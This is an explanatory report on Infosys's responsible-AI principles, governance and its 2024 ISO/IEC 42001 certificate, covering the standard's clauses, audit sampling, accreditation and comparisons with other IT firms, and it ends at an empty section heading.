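# Infosys's Responsible AI Framework and Its ISO/IEC 42001 Certification

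## Infosys and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard

Infosys is an Indian information-technology (IT) services company that builds, connects, modernises and runs computer systems for other organisations. It began in 1981 in a small apartment office in Pune. According to Infosys' *Integrated Annual Report for the Financial Year 2025-26* (2026), it now has 328,594 employees and 1,965 active clients, and its revenue was about $20.2 billion in the year to March 2026. North America accounted for 56 per cent of that revenue and India for less than 3 per cent. *Unlock Value, Responsibly* (2026), Infosys' environmental and social report, lists services ranging from writing and maintaining applications to cybersecurity, consulting and running clients' business processes. The chief executive said that AI made up 10.5 per cent of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, up from 8.2 per cent a quarter earlier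 (Gandharv, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*, 2026). That is roughly $540 million of the quarter's $5.145 billion revenue.

In May 2024, Infosys announced that its AI management system had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations direct and check their work with AI. Most of the public evidence about that system and the responsible-AI framework around it comes from Infosys or its business partners.

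### A user, builder and adviser

Infosys uses AI in its own operations and builds AI systems for clients, with more than 4,600 AI projects under way by its own count. It also sells advice on governing AI. The strategy chapter of its *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26* divides its AI business into six areas, including "AI Trust", which covers risk assessment, policy design, security testing and governance for clients. A certificate for the company's own governance therefore also serves as a sales credential, which is a reason to read its account of that governance with some care.

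Much of Infosys's client work relies on other companies' models. For the car-rental company Hertz, Infosys analysed nearly three million lines of old COBOL code with tools that included OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, then rebuilt the business logic as modern software for Amazon's cloud. For the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, it helped build a document-search system on Microsoft's Azure AI services. If such software goes wrong, the fault may lie in the underlying model, in what Infosys built around it, or in how the client uses it.

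Infosys also often works inside the client's computing environment. It described this arrangement in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which contains its answers to a voluntary questionnaire on AI risk practices that the G7 countries began and the OECD publishes. For client projects, the company wrote, it keeps model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), algorithms and datasets in isolated infrastructure within that environment. Client contracts determine who sees the results of risk evaluations, and client requirements determine how Infosys implements measures such as labelling AI-generated content. So Infosys can set rules for all its own staff, but for a large share of its projects it shares control over the finished system with at least one other party, and usually more.

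### What a management-system standard covers

In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, their first management-system standard for AI. ISO uses "management system" to mean the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its affairs. The standard has the same clause structure as two older ones, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as sharing a template with ISO/IEC 27001 rather than deriving from it. A company that already runs an information-security system can thus extend its existing audits, document controls and management reviews to AI.

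According to ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the standard offers a way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organisation and does not address the details of specific AI applications. An audit against it therefore differs from a product test. To test a face-recognition model, for example, an evaluator runs labelled photographs through it and calculates its error rate, perhaps separately for men and women or for different age groups. An auditor of an AI management system, who need not run the model, checks whether the company decided beforehand what error rate it would accept, whether someone competent ran the test and kept the results, and whether anybody acted on them.

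Scholars who have written on the standard agree on this limit. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes an extra layer of assurance for AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, notes that the standard prescribes no architecture, assigns no technical security levels to components, and does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude that it does not certify lawfulness or fairness either. Other instruments examine individual systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which assessors use to examine a single AI application step by step and collect evidence on its technical properties. ISO and the IEC also have a companion document, ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact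 of a single AI system, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that it is guidance and organisations cannot be certified against it.

There is still a good argument for assessing the organisation, because a test describes one version of a system on one date, and AI systems change. Some continue learning in use, and a supplier can replace the model underneath an application. A company with thousands of projects needs a routine for catching these changes, which a test report does not provide. However, a sound routine can still let a bad system through, and an outsider cannot tell from the certificate whether it has.

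The certificate also does not settle legal questions. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system that meets a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A standard is harmonised once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, and Darapaneni and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 is not such a standard. It now has a European edition, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists in its Slovenian version, but European adoption alone does not bring the presumption. *AI Cards* (2024) cites an earlier analysis by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found ISO/IEC 42001 and the related risk-management guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, insufficient for the Act's requirements.

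### The requirements, clause by clause

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain the binding requirements, and their order follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. Roughly, clauses 4 to 7 cover setting up the management system, clause 8 its operation, clause 9 checking and clause 10 corrections. The Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national standards body, adopted the international text without deviations in July 2024, and its *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it in full.

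**Clause 4 (context and scope)** requires the organisation to identify the laws, contracts, norms and internal aims that affect its use of AI, who has a stake in that use, and what those parties require. It must also determine its own role towards each AI system. The roles listed include providers, producers (a group that includes developers and deployers), customers, partners, people affected by the system, and public authorities. Partners include system integrators, which assemble other companies' components into a working whole. Infosys plausibly fits four of these descriptions, depending on the project, and its role affects which requirements apply and how far. The organisation must also define and document the scope of the management system. The scope may cover all or only part of the company, so one must know it to interpret a certificate.

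**Clause 5**, on leadership, requires top management to establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, provides a framework for setting objectives, and commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also provide resources and assign someone the responsibility and authority to keep the management system in line with the standard and report on its performance. At Infosys, a central Responsible AI Office does much of the corresponding work.

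Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the standard's substance, including the risk assessment, the impact assessment and the selection of controls. It also requires the organisation to set AI objectives, monitor them and make them measurable "if practicable". The organisation can therefore leave an aim such as fairness in general terms if it can argue that it has no workable measure for it.

**Clause 7 (support)** requires people whose work affects AI performance to be competent through education, training or experience, and the organisation must keep evidence of this. Staff must know the AI policy and the consequences of ignoring it. The clause also sets rules for who approves documents, who can change them and how long they are kept.

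**Clause 8 (operation)** requires the organisation to carry out what it planned. It must repeat its risk and impact assessments at intervals it chooses or when significant changes occur, monitor whether its controls work, and keep the results. It must also control relevant processes, products and services from outside suppliers. This is one of the standard's more demanding requirements for a company that builds on other firms' models, since the supplier may disclose little about how it trained a model or when it will change it.

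Under **Clause 9 (performance evaluation)**, the organisation decides what to measure and how, conducts internal audits with auditors it selects for objectivity and impartiality, and reports the results to top management. External certification audits are carried out in addition to the internal ones.

**Clause 10** covers improvement. When the organisation finds that it has failed to meet a requirement (a "nonconformity"), it must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar cases elsewhere, and check whether the remedy worked.

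### Risk, impact and the choice of controls

The standard has two kinds of assessment with different starting points. The AI risk assessment starts from the organisation's AI objectives, and the organisation identifies risks that help or hinder it in reaching them. Clause 3 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", a positive or negative deviation from what was expected. *AI Cards* criticises the same definition in ISO/IEC 23894 as unrelated to potential harm to individuals. This criticism applies only in part to ISO/IEC 42001, because clause 6 also requires the organisation to analyse consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The organisation then estimates likelihood where it can, determines the level of each risk, and compares it with its own criteria.

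Clause 6.1.4 requires an AI system impact assessment, which must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of governance frameworks, describes the impact assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact, but the clause contains no such threshold. The accompanying guidance leaves the organisation to define in its own procedures when an assessment is due, and suggests basing this on the criticality of the purpose, the complexity of the technology, the level of automation and the sensitivity of the data.

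Once the organisation knows its risks, it decides how to treat them and which controls it needs. A control is any measure that changes a risk or keeps it from growing, such as a policy, a test, an approval step or a log. Annex A provides a reference list of 38 controls in nine groups, a count that *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* also gives.

| Group in Annex A | Controls | An example |
|---|---|---|
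| Policies related to AI | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Run a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data resources of a system |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess and document potential societal impacts |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Define verification measures and criteria for their use |
| Data for AI systems | 5 | Record where data came from |
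| Information for interested parties | 4 | Let interested parties report adverse impacts |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep use within a system's intended purpose |
| Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among all parties |

The last group is the most relevant to a company like Infosys. Under its guidance in Annex B, an organisation should document every party in a system's life cycle and determine what each is responsible for. A supplier can treat some risks by informing the customer, for instance about the conditions under which a system gives valid results, so that the customer can manage them. This is sensible where the customer runs the system, but it also allows the supplier to count a risk as treated once a manual describes it. The supplier's management system does not cover whether the customer then acts on that information.

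An organisation need not adopt all 38 controls. It must compare its chosen controls with Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one, then write a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may leave out a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no external requirement calls for it. It may also add controls of its own. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have rather different safeguards, and their statements of applicability would show the differences. The standard does not require the organisation to publish its necessary controls, only to make them available to interested parties "as appropriate".

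### What one control leaves open

The standard's controls on impact assessment set some requirements and leave some decisions to the organisation. Suppose a services company builds a tool that ranks job applicants for a bank. If the company's statement of applicability includes these controls, it must have an assessment process, assess and document the tool's potential effects on individuals and society throughout the tool's life cycle, and keep the results for "a defined period". Under the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the company should consider whether the tool affects people's legal position or life opportunities, which a hiring tool does. It should also take account of groups with particular protection needs, such as elderly people and workers, and consider recording predictable failures and the arrangements for human oversight.

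An auditor could check all of that. But the company chooses who performs the assessment, and it can choose the team that built the tool. No control requires it to consult job applicants. The company also sets the retention period and decides which outside parties, if any, see the result.

The largest decision the standard leaves to the company is how much risk to accept. Clause 6 requires criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, and an assessment method that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated, but Annex A sets no maximum error rate or measure of fairness. Suppose an assessment finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants over 50 at 1.5 times the rate of younger ones. One company might judge this unacceptable and withdraw the tool. Another might add a human reviewer, record the remaining risk and have the designated manager accept it, as clause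 6 provides. Age-discrimination law may forbid the second option, and the company's AI policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements. Where the law is unclear or doesn't cover the case, both companies could conform to the standard, as long as each had set its criteria, followed its process and kept the records.

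## What Infosys's own documents say about its principles and governance

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own limits on risk, so the search for Infosys's limits has to start with what it has published. Since 2023 the company has issued several sets of responsible-AI principles, a description of its governance and its answers to the HAIP questionnaire. These documents overlap a good deal and contain hardly any numbers.

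### From a vision statement to an AI Policy

Infosys (2023) began with a public vision statement, which called fairness, transparency and accountability "paramount". On 27 February 2024 the company turned responsible AI into a product line. In a press release, Infosys (2024) announced the Responsible AI Suite, a set of more than ten offerings within Topaz, its brand for AI services. The offerings fall into three groups:

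- **Scan** covers finding risks, vulnerabilities and legal obligations. One tool, Watchtower, monitors new threats and laws.
- **Shield** covers technical protection, such as guardrails that check both the prompts users send to a generative model and the output it returns.
- **Steer** is advice, including AI strategy, legal consultation and contract reviews.

Clients buy these services, so Scan, Shield and Steer mainly describe what Infosys sells. They reveal less about how it governs its own work.

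Infosys later published two longer lists of principles. *GenAI Integrated Data Management Solution for Intelligent and Secure Data Transmission* (2024), a technical paper on data exchange, sets out eight "pillars" of a "Responsible AI Policy framework". *The Decent Dozen*, an undated article, lists twelve design principles that Infosys says it developed from research and more than 200 client projects. The article mentions the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it dates from May 2024 or later.

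Infosys's most recent account of its AI principles and governance is in its environmental, social and governance (ESG) report for 2025-26. The chapter *Corporate governance* summarises the company's vision in ten points, lists eight operational safeguards and names an AI Policy that governs its responsible-AI work.

Infosys does not appear to have published its AI Policy. Its annual report lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards the company has adopted, and links to its code of conduct and its policies on bribery, suppliers, and health and safety, among others, but not to an AI policy. The policy presumably exists, since the standard requires one and an auditor would have asked for it. But outsiders cannot see what it forbids, who may grant exceptions or what happens to staff who break it. Wipro, an Indian competitor, has published its own policy, *Responsible Use and Development of AI*,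 on its website.

### Comparing the principles

| Subject | Eight pillars (2024) | Twelve principles (undated) | Ten points (2025-26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Own item | Own item | Own item, with human rights |
| Fairness | Own item | Own item | Own item |
| Transparency | Own item, plus one for explainability | Own item | Own item |
| Accountability | Own item | Within auditing and model validation | Own item |
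| Security | Own item | Own item | Absent |
| Human control | Own item | Own item | Absent |
| Accuracy | Own item | Within model validation | Absent |
| Legal compliance | Within accountability | Own item | Absent |
| Preventing harm | Absent | Own item | Own item |
| Environment | Absent | Own item | Own item, with social impact |
| Intellectual property | Absent | Own item | Within human rights |
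| A central responsible-AI team | Absent | Own item | Absent |
| Wider access to AI | Absent | Absent | Own item |

Privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability appear in all three lists. Security and human control are missing from the ten points, but Infosys has probably not dropped them, because the safeguards in the same chapter include restricted access to sensitive applications and oversight of high-risk uses. The company seems to treat its lists loosely, since the 2024 paper alone has seven pillars in the text, eight in a table and nine in a diagram. An auditor would need to know which list staff must follow, which the unpublished policy presumably specifies.

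The lists also differ on bias. In the 2024 paper, Infosys wrote that avoiding biased data altogether is impractical and that the aim should be to document and reduce bias. In the ESG report, the company says it "prioritizes eliminating bias". The earlier aim is more modest and more useful, because an auditor can check a record of known biases but can hardly confirm that none remain.

Only a few of the principles are specific enough to check. The security principle lists attacks that a system should withstand, including prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads), jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and poisoning (corrupting its training data). A tester could try each attack and count how often it succeeds. The auditing principle calls for documentation and for internal and third-party audits, and a reviewer could check whether these exist.

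The sustainability principle calls for "minimal" computing resources but gives no baseline. According to Infosys's *ESG Databook 2025-26*, the company's data centres used 11,145 megawatt-hours of energy in the year to March 2026, up from 10,734 the year before. They also became more efficient, using 1.50 units of energy in total for each unit that reached the computing equipment, down from 1.56. But these figures do not separate AI from other computing, and they leave out AI that runs on the machines of clients or cloud providers.

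Fairness is harder still to check, because it has several competing definitions. The 2024 paper lists four, including "demographic parity", which requires a system to approve the same share of each group, and "equalised odds", which requires it to make errors at the same rates in each group. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 applicants in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A model that approved exactly those 100 people would make no errors, so it would satisfy equalised odds, but it would fail demographic parity because it would approve 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. Anyone who promises a fair system has to choose a definition and decide how large a gap to accept, and Infosys does neither in its published principles.

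The principles can also conflict. In the same paper, Infosys acknowledges that making a model easier to explain may make it less accurate, but it lists both explainability and accuracy as pillars without ranking them. In the article on the twelve principles, Infosys recommends "score-based evaluations" for all parameters but gives no scores for its own systems. It also acknowledges that many measures are hard to quantify, especially those of social impact.

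### Who is responsible for what

The Responsible AI Office has the widest role. In the 2024 press release, Infosys described it as the central body for AI governance, responsible for risk strategy, standards, policies and guidelines. According to the ESG report, it also assesses AI risks, puts controls in place and supports audits of high-impact AI use cases. According to the HAIP report, the Office also monitors newly discovered vulnerabilities, identifies the affected projects and sends fixes to their teams. Infosys's *Market Scan Report* (2026), which the Office produces, lists Syed Ahmed as the Office's global head in June 2026.

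Infosys says the Office also provides responsible-AI solutions to businesses and operates "under the Infosys Topaz umbrella." Its staff are likely to hear of new risks early because they see many clients' problems, but the team writing the internal rules therefore belongs to a business that earns money when AI projects go ahead. In its descriptions of the Office, Infosys does not say whom the head reports to. Knowing this would help an outsider judge how easily the Office could stop a profitable project.

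According to Infosys's HAIP report, the risk assessment for every AI use case includes a legal check on intellectual property and a data-privacy check. The legal, risk and security teams take part in joint reviews of incidents and AI risks. Infosys also shares information about these incidents and risks through an internal governance forum and what it calls the "AI War Room".

Infosys uses the common "three lines of defence" model for risk in general. Business units, the first line, make decisions and manage the resulting risks. Specialist functions such as information security, data privacy, legal and compliance form the second line, which tracks and reports on those risks. Internal audit, the third line, independently checks the whole arrangement. The annual report lists seven second-line functions and ends the list with "etc." The Responsible AI Office is not among the seven, so it is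 unclear whether it counts as a check on the business or as part of it.

The Risk Management Committee, made up of seven independent directors in March 2026, has the main responsibility for risk at board level. Its ten listed duties cover strategic, operational and cybersecurity risks but do not mention AI. The committee met four times in the year to March 2026 and "periodically" reviewed generative AI, under an agenda item that also covered reputation, competition, currency movements and regulation. Its cybersecurity sub-committee reviewed "Security for AI" under an item that included cloud security and quantum computing. The annual report does not show how long directors spent discussing AI or what they decided about it.

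The same annual report, written for shareholders, describes "Artificial Intelligence (AI) risks" in its table of key risks as the danger that Infosys will adapt its services to AI too slowly and lose contracts, market share and profit. The remedies are mostly new offerings and better-trained engineers. Privacy, cybersecurity and regulation have their own entries, but none covers AI systems treating people unfairly. This is not very surprising, because a company's risk table exists to protect the company. But ISO/IEC 42001 also requires Infosys to assess effects on individuals and society, and the report gives no sign that the results reach the board.

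### Risk levels and routine duties

The HAIP report contains the most concrete account of Infosys's rules. The OECD's website carries two versions of Infosys's answers, which the company dated 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. In them, Infosys divides AI systems into four risk levels that closely resemble the categories of the European Union's AI Act.

| Level | Infosys's description | Closest category in the AI Act |
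|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and safety | Specific banned practices, such as social scoring |
| High | Significant effect on fundamental rights and safety; "stringent obligations" before deployment | Safety components of certain regulated products, and specific uses in areas such as recruitment, education and credit |
| Limited | Basic transparency, such as telling users that they are interacting with AI | Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems |
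| Minimal | Little or no risk; the lightest requirements | Other systems, with few specific duties |

The main difference is how a system gets its level. The AI Act relies heavily on lists, so a tool that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk area. Under Infosys's published description, somebody must judge whether the tool has a "significant" effect on rights and safety, and two reasonable people could disagree. An assessor who placed the tool in the limited level might ask for little more than a notice to applicants. Infosys may well give its assessors a more detailed list, but the HAIP report does not include one. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Infosys's four levels have no equivalent, though those rules apply mainly to the companies that supply its models.

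Infosys goes further than the Act in requiring an impact and risk assessment for every AI use case. The HAIP report lists no exception for low-risk systems or for countries outside the EU. The Act reserves its most detailed risk-management duties for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Infosys could have chosen a threshold and assessed impacts only above it.

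A rule this broad also takes a lot of work to follow well. Infosys counts more than 4,600 AI projects, so it probably needs thousands of assessments, and a rushed assessment may be little better than none. It would help an outsider judge the process to know how many assessments Infosys has completed, how many systems it placed in each level, and how many it rejected or sent back, but the HAIP report gives none of these figures.

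According to the report, Infosys also updates its AI governance policies every year, or sooner if a new law, a new risk, an audit or a change in technology calls for it. It trains "relevant staff" through workshops, online courses and briefings. In its article on the twelve principles, the company recommends such training for all employees, but it is not clear whether Infosys meets that standard. It gives no completion rate for the training, although it does give one for a comparable duty in the ESG report, where it says that all of its suppliers have accepted its supplier code of conduct.

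The Responsible AI Office keeps a central record of reported AI incidents. Staff look for the root cause of each incident and track the case until they close it. This procedure would allow Infosys to notice when the same fault appears in several projects.

Some of the answers are too broad to take literally. When asked how it protects copyright, Infosys replied that "AI systems are trained on ethically sourced, licensed datasets", without distinguishing the models it trains from the OpenAI and Anthropic models it also builds on. The statement may be true of Infosys's own models, but the company did not choose the training data for the others.

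### How much outsiders have checked

The OECD does not check whether HAIP answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a page about a trial of the questionnaire's next version, says its staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". They check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. A place on the OECD's list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD can remove it from the list if they turn out to be inaccurate.

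In its announcement, Infosys says that it was invited to take part in recognition of its strong AI governance, and that it was the first Indian organisation to do so. The second claim is consistent with the record up to late November 2025, when none of the 24 organisations that had submitted reports came from India. But any organisation in an eligible country that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part, so participation is not evidence of good governance.

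The count comes from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), who studied those 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports hard to compare. Some organisations wrote about the whole company while others mixed company policy with details of particular models, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Infosys's later report is 13 pages long. The researchers recommended stronger verification and thought that public reporting alone was unlikely to ensure good risk management, but they valued it as a signal of which risks an organisation takes seriously and as a way for companies to learn from one another. Infosys's answers are useful in that way because they show that the company has assigned duties and committed itself to procedures, which a client could then ask to see in operation.

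Deloitte's Indian firm did a stricter check, but of the "BRSR Core", a set of sustainability indicators that India's securities regulator prescribes for company reports. According to the annual report, the figures it checked included energy, water, emissions, waste, safety, wages, harassment complaints and data breaches. None of the indicators concerns AI governance. Deloitte also read the rest of the annual and ESG reports for material inconsistencies and had none to report, but it expressly gave no assurance on those parts.

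An assurer may still have checked an AI-related figure outside the Core list, because Deloitte also assured some other selected disclosures and the *ESG Databook* has its own independent assurance statement. But the responsible-AI passages in the ESG report's governance chapter contain only descriptions and commitments, with no figures for an assurer to test.

The documents contain even less evidence of results. In the HAIP questionnaire, companies are asked which findings from safety evaluations and adversarial tests they include in their public documentation. Infosys answered that its documentation is on "internal portals and websites", where developers can read what their access rights allow. It shares information on incidents with clients and regulators "as appropriate", and reports them publicly only when compliance rules or a contract require it. An absence of published incidents therefore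 does not show that Infosys has had none. Many companies would give the same answer, since clients rarely want their failures made public.

Infosys must publish information about data breaches every year, and Deloitte checks it. A leak of customers' records by an Infosys chatbot could therefore appear in the published figures. If an Infosys hiring tool wrongly rejected qualified women, the Responsible AI Office should record the incident and look for the cause, but the rejected applicants might never hear of it unless a law or contract required disclosure.

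## The 2024 certification and what an audit can show

Infosys's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from TUV India, a certification body in the German testing group TÜV NORD. Infosys announced it on 7 May 2024 in a press release that is still the company's fullest public account of the certification (Infosys, 2024).

Infosys wrote in the release that following the standard lets it "embed strong AI management practices" in client work, internal use and product development. This is a statement about what the standard makes possible, though it could be read as describing the whole company. Infosys did not say which activities and sites the certificate covers, when it expires, how long the audit took or what problems, if any, the auditors found.

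Two TUV India executives praised Infosys. Rahul Nayak credited its approach with "ensuring ethical and efficient AI deployment", which an audit of procedures cannot establish. Manish Bhuptani spoke of having "supported" Infosys. He probably meant the audit, since international rules forbid certification bodies from advising clients on management systems they certify.

### The certificate's dates and scope

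Infosys's website lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as valid until 29 March 2027. Such certificates normally last three years, so it probably dates from about 30 March 2024, less than four months after ISO and the IEC published the standard. The auditors would have had only a short operating record to examine, unless Infosys had started from a draft of the standard. Some companies did. In October 2023, SGS, another certification body, certified the construction-software company AI Clearing to the final draft (SGS, 2023).

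The list gives no scope or sites either. On the same page, Infosys says its information-security certification covers about 90 per cent of employees, and its environmental and safety certificates cover locations with about 85 per cent of the workforce. It gives no such figure for its AI certificate, so a client cannot tell whether it covers all 4,600 AI projects, a few business units or mainly the central governance process.

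Scopes vary a great deal. LRQA (2026) certified ANS, a British IT company, for its role as a user of third-party AI tools such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. At the other end is Mphasis, an IT services company based in Bengaluru. Its certificate, from TÜV SÜD (2025), covers the development, provision and use of AI for client services and support functions. It lists 17 sites in India, the United States, Canada and Britain, and gives the version and date of the statement of applicability, so a client knows exactly which document to ask for. (TÜV SÜD and TÜV NORD are separate groups.)

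Infosys appears to have kept its certificate valid. *Performance* (2026), a page of its ESG report for 2025-26, lists the certification among those the company holds, and its HAIP report of January 2026 refers to "periodic external audits for ISO 42001". Infosys must pass a renewal audit to keep the certificate beyond March 2027.

### How a certification audit works

The general rules are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems. The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the main documents, such as the AI policy, the risk method and the statement of applicability, to judge whether the organisation is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they check whether people follow these documents. An auditor might pick one project, ask for its impact assessment and test results, see who approved it and when, and ask the project manager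 what happened to the risks listed in the assessment.

Auditors grade each nonconformity as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its purpose. If a company had no working process for impact assessments, for example, the certification body could not issue a certificate until it had verified a correction. For a minor one, such as a single late review, the company needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. Someone outside the audit team then decides whether to certify the company.

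After that, the auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, which covers part of the system. In the third year they carry out a recertification audit of the whole system. Mphasis's certificate, for example, is valid for three years, subject to annual audits. If Infosys's certificate follows the same schedule, the company has been through at least two surveillance audits. Infosys has not published the results of any of these audits, and few companies do.

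Auditors cannot examine everything, so their findings depend on the sample. For a company with many similar sites, the usual starting point is the square root of the number of sites, rounded up, plus the central office. For 17 sites that means five. This rule comes from the International Accreditation Forum, an association of the authorities that oversee certifiers. India's authority, NABCB, applies it to AI audits in its *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026).

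The same limit applies to projects. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's 4,600 projects had skipped their impact assessment, and an auditor checked 20 projects at random. The chance of missing all of the projects that skipped it would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If only 1 per cent had skipped it, which would still be 46 projects, the chance would be about 82 per cent. Auditors can improve these odds by checking the riskiest projects first. An audit is still much more likely to catch a widespread failure than a rare one, even though a single badly governed system can do a lot of harm.

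### Accreditation

ISO does not certify anyone, and any firm can offer to audit companies against its standards. National authorities check these firms through accreditation, which involves examining a certification body's procedures and observing some of its audits. UKAS, the British authority, says accreditation confirms that a certifier has the necessary competence, impartiality and consistency.

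*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports a warning from Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first firm that Canada's authority accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Costa warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms because nobody independent has checked those firms. His own firm competes with them, but his point is fair.

Infosys got its certificate before accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 was widely available to certifiers. The American authority, ANAB, opened its programme for the standard in January 2024, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an article by its parent organisation, ANSI. It accredited its first certifier, Schellman (2024), that September. The Dutch authority, RvA, had accredited DNV and BSI by December 2024. The British authority, UKAS, accredited its first certifier, BSI, in November 2025, according to BSI (2025). India's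 authority, the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), gained regional recognition for AI management systems on 12 August 2025, according to APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025). So TUV India very probably had no accreditation for this standard when it certified Infosys.

TUV India may have gained accreditation since. Accreditation can also cover certificates that a certifier has already issued. When ANAB accredited the American audit firm A-LIGN, the firm said its existing customers would now have accredited certificates. TUV India's parent obtained British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which it celebrated in January 2026, but TÜV NORD (2026) did not say whether this covers TUV India.

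Other evidence suggests that the certificate was not accredited. In TÜV NORD's *ISO 42001*, a page promoting TUV India's services, Nayak describes the certification audit as the work of "an accredited certification body" but does not claim that TUV India is accredited for this standard. TÜV NORD's *TUV India receives NABCB Accreditation for Asset Management System* (2025) reports an accreditation that TUV India announced in December 2025, but it is for asset management. Infosys also mentions accreditation when it describes its privacy certificate but not its AI certificate. This evidence is not conclusive, but the certificate itself would probably settle the question, because an accredited certificate normally carries the accreditor's symbol.

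An unaccredited audit can still be careful, but in spring 2024 certifiers also lacked a finished standard for auditing AI management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) published that standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It adds to the general rules for certifiers on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, audit time, the sampling of sites and the contents of a certificate.

NABCB aligned its criteria with ISO/IEC 42006 in April 2026. A certifier must now base audit time on whether the client produces, provides or uses AI, or some combination, as Infosys does. It must also define technical areas by AI risk, complexity and the client's business, so it can choose auditors who understand, for example, medical models. If an NABCB-accredited body carries out Infosys's renewal audit under these rules, readers can trust the result more than the 2024 certificate.

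### Who was first

Infosys claims to be "among the first IT services companies globally" to earn the certification, and other companies' announcement dates support this. Angel One's *Datamatics Global Services Attains ISO 42001:2023* (2024) reports that Datamatics, another Indian IT company, announced its certificate on 27 June 2024, seven weeks after Infosys. BSI (2024), one of the largest certification bodies, announced in October 2024 that it had issued its first certificate for the standard, to KPMG Australia. The consulting firm BCG (2026) said in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 certified organisations of any kind. If that is roughly right, Infosys was early among all certified organisations, not only IT services companies.

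Infosys's claim to be "among the first" certified is vague. The Tribune's *Quadrasystems.net among the first in India to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023* makes the same claim about a much smaller company. IBM's *AI at scale* repeats Infosys's claim, but IBM supplied software for Infosys's AI management system, so it is not an independent source.

On 16 December 2024, Cognizant (2024), an American competitor, announced that it was the first global IT services company with an *accredited* ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which DNV had issued under its new Dutch accreditation. This is compatible with Infosys's claim, because Infosys was certified seven months earlier but has never said that its certificate was accredited. *Set the standard with ISO 42001*, by the analyst firm HFS Research, omits the word "accredited" and so wrongly calls Cognizant the first global IT services provider with the certification.

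Being early matters less now that competitors have caught up.

| Company | Date | Certification body | Accreditor | Scope made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys | May 2024 | TUV India | Not stated | General description; no sites |
| Cognizant | December 2024 | DNV | RvA (Netherlands) | No formal scope in the announcement |
| Mphasis | August 2025 | TÜV SÜD South Asia | NABCB (India) | Full scope and 17 sites |
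| HCLTech | July 2026 | Schellman | ANAB (United States) | Main services and one platform |

CRN Asia's *Mphasis achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification for responsible AI governance* reports that Mphasis's certificate was issued under NABCB accreditation. HCLTech (2026), an Indian company with more than 227,000 employees, says its certificate covers software engineering, IT operations, business-process services and its AI Force platform, "within the defined scope" of its management system. Its ERS unit holds a separate certificate from another body, DQS. A buyer comparing large IT companies in late 2026 will therefore learn little from Infosys's certification alone. The buyer would learn more from the scope, the accreditor and the statement of applicability. Mphasis has published its scope, but Infosys has not.

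### What the certificate means in law

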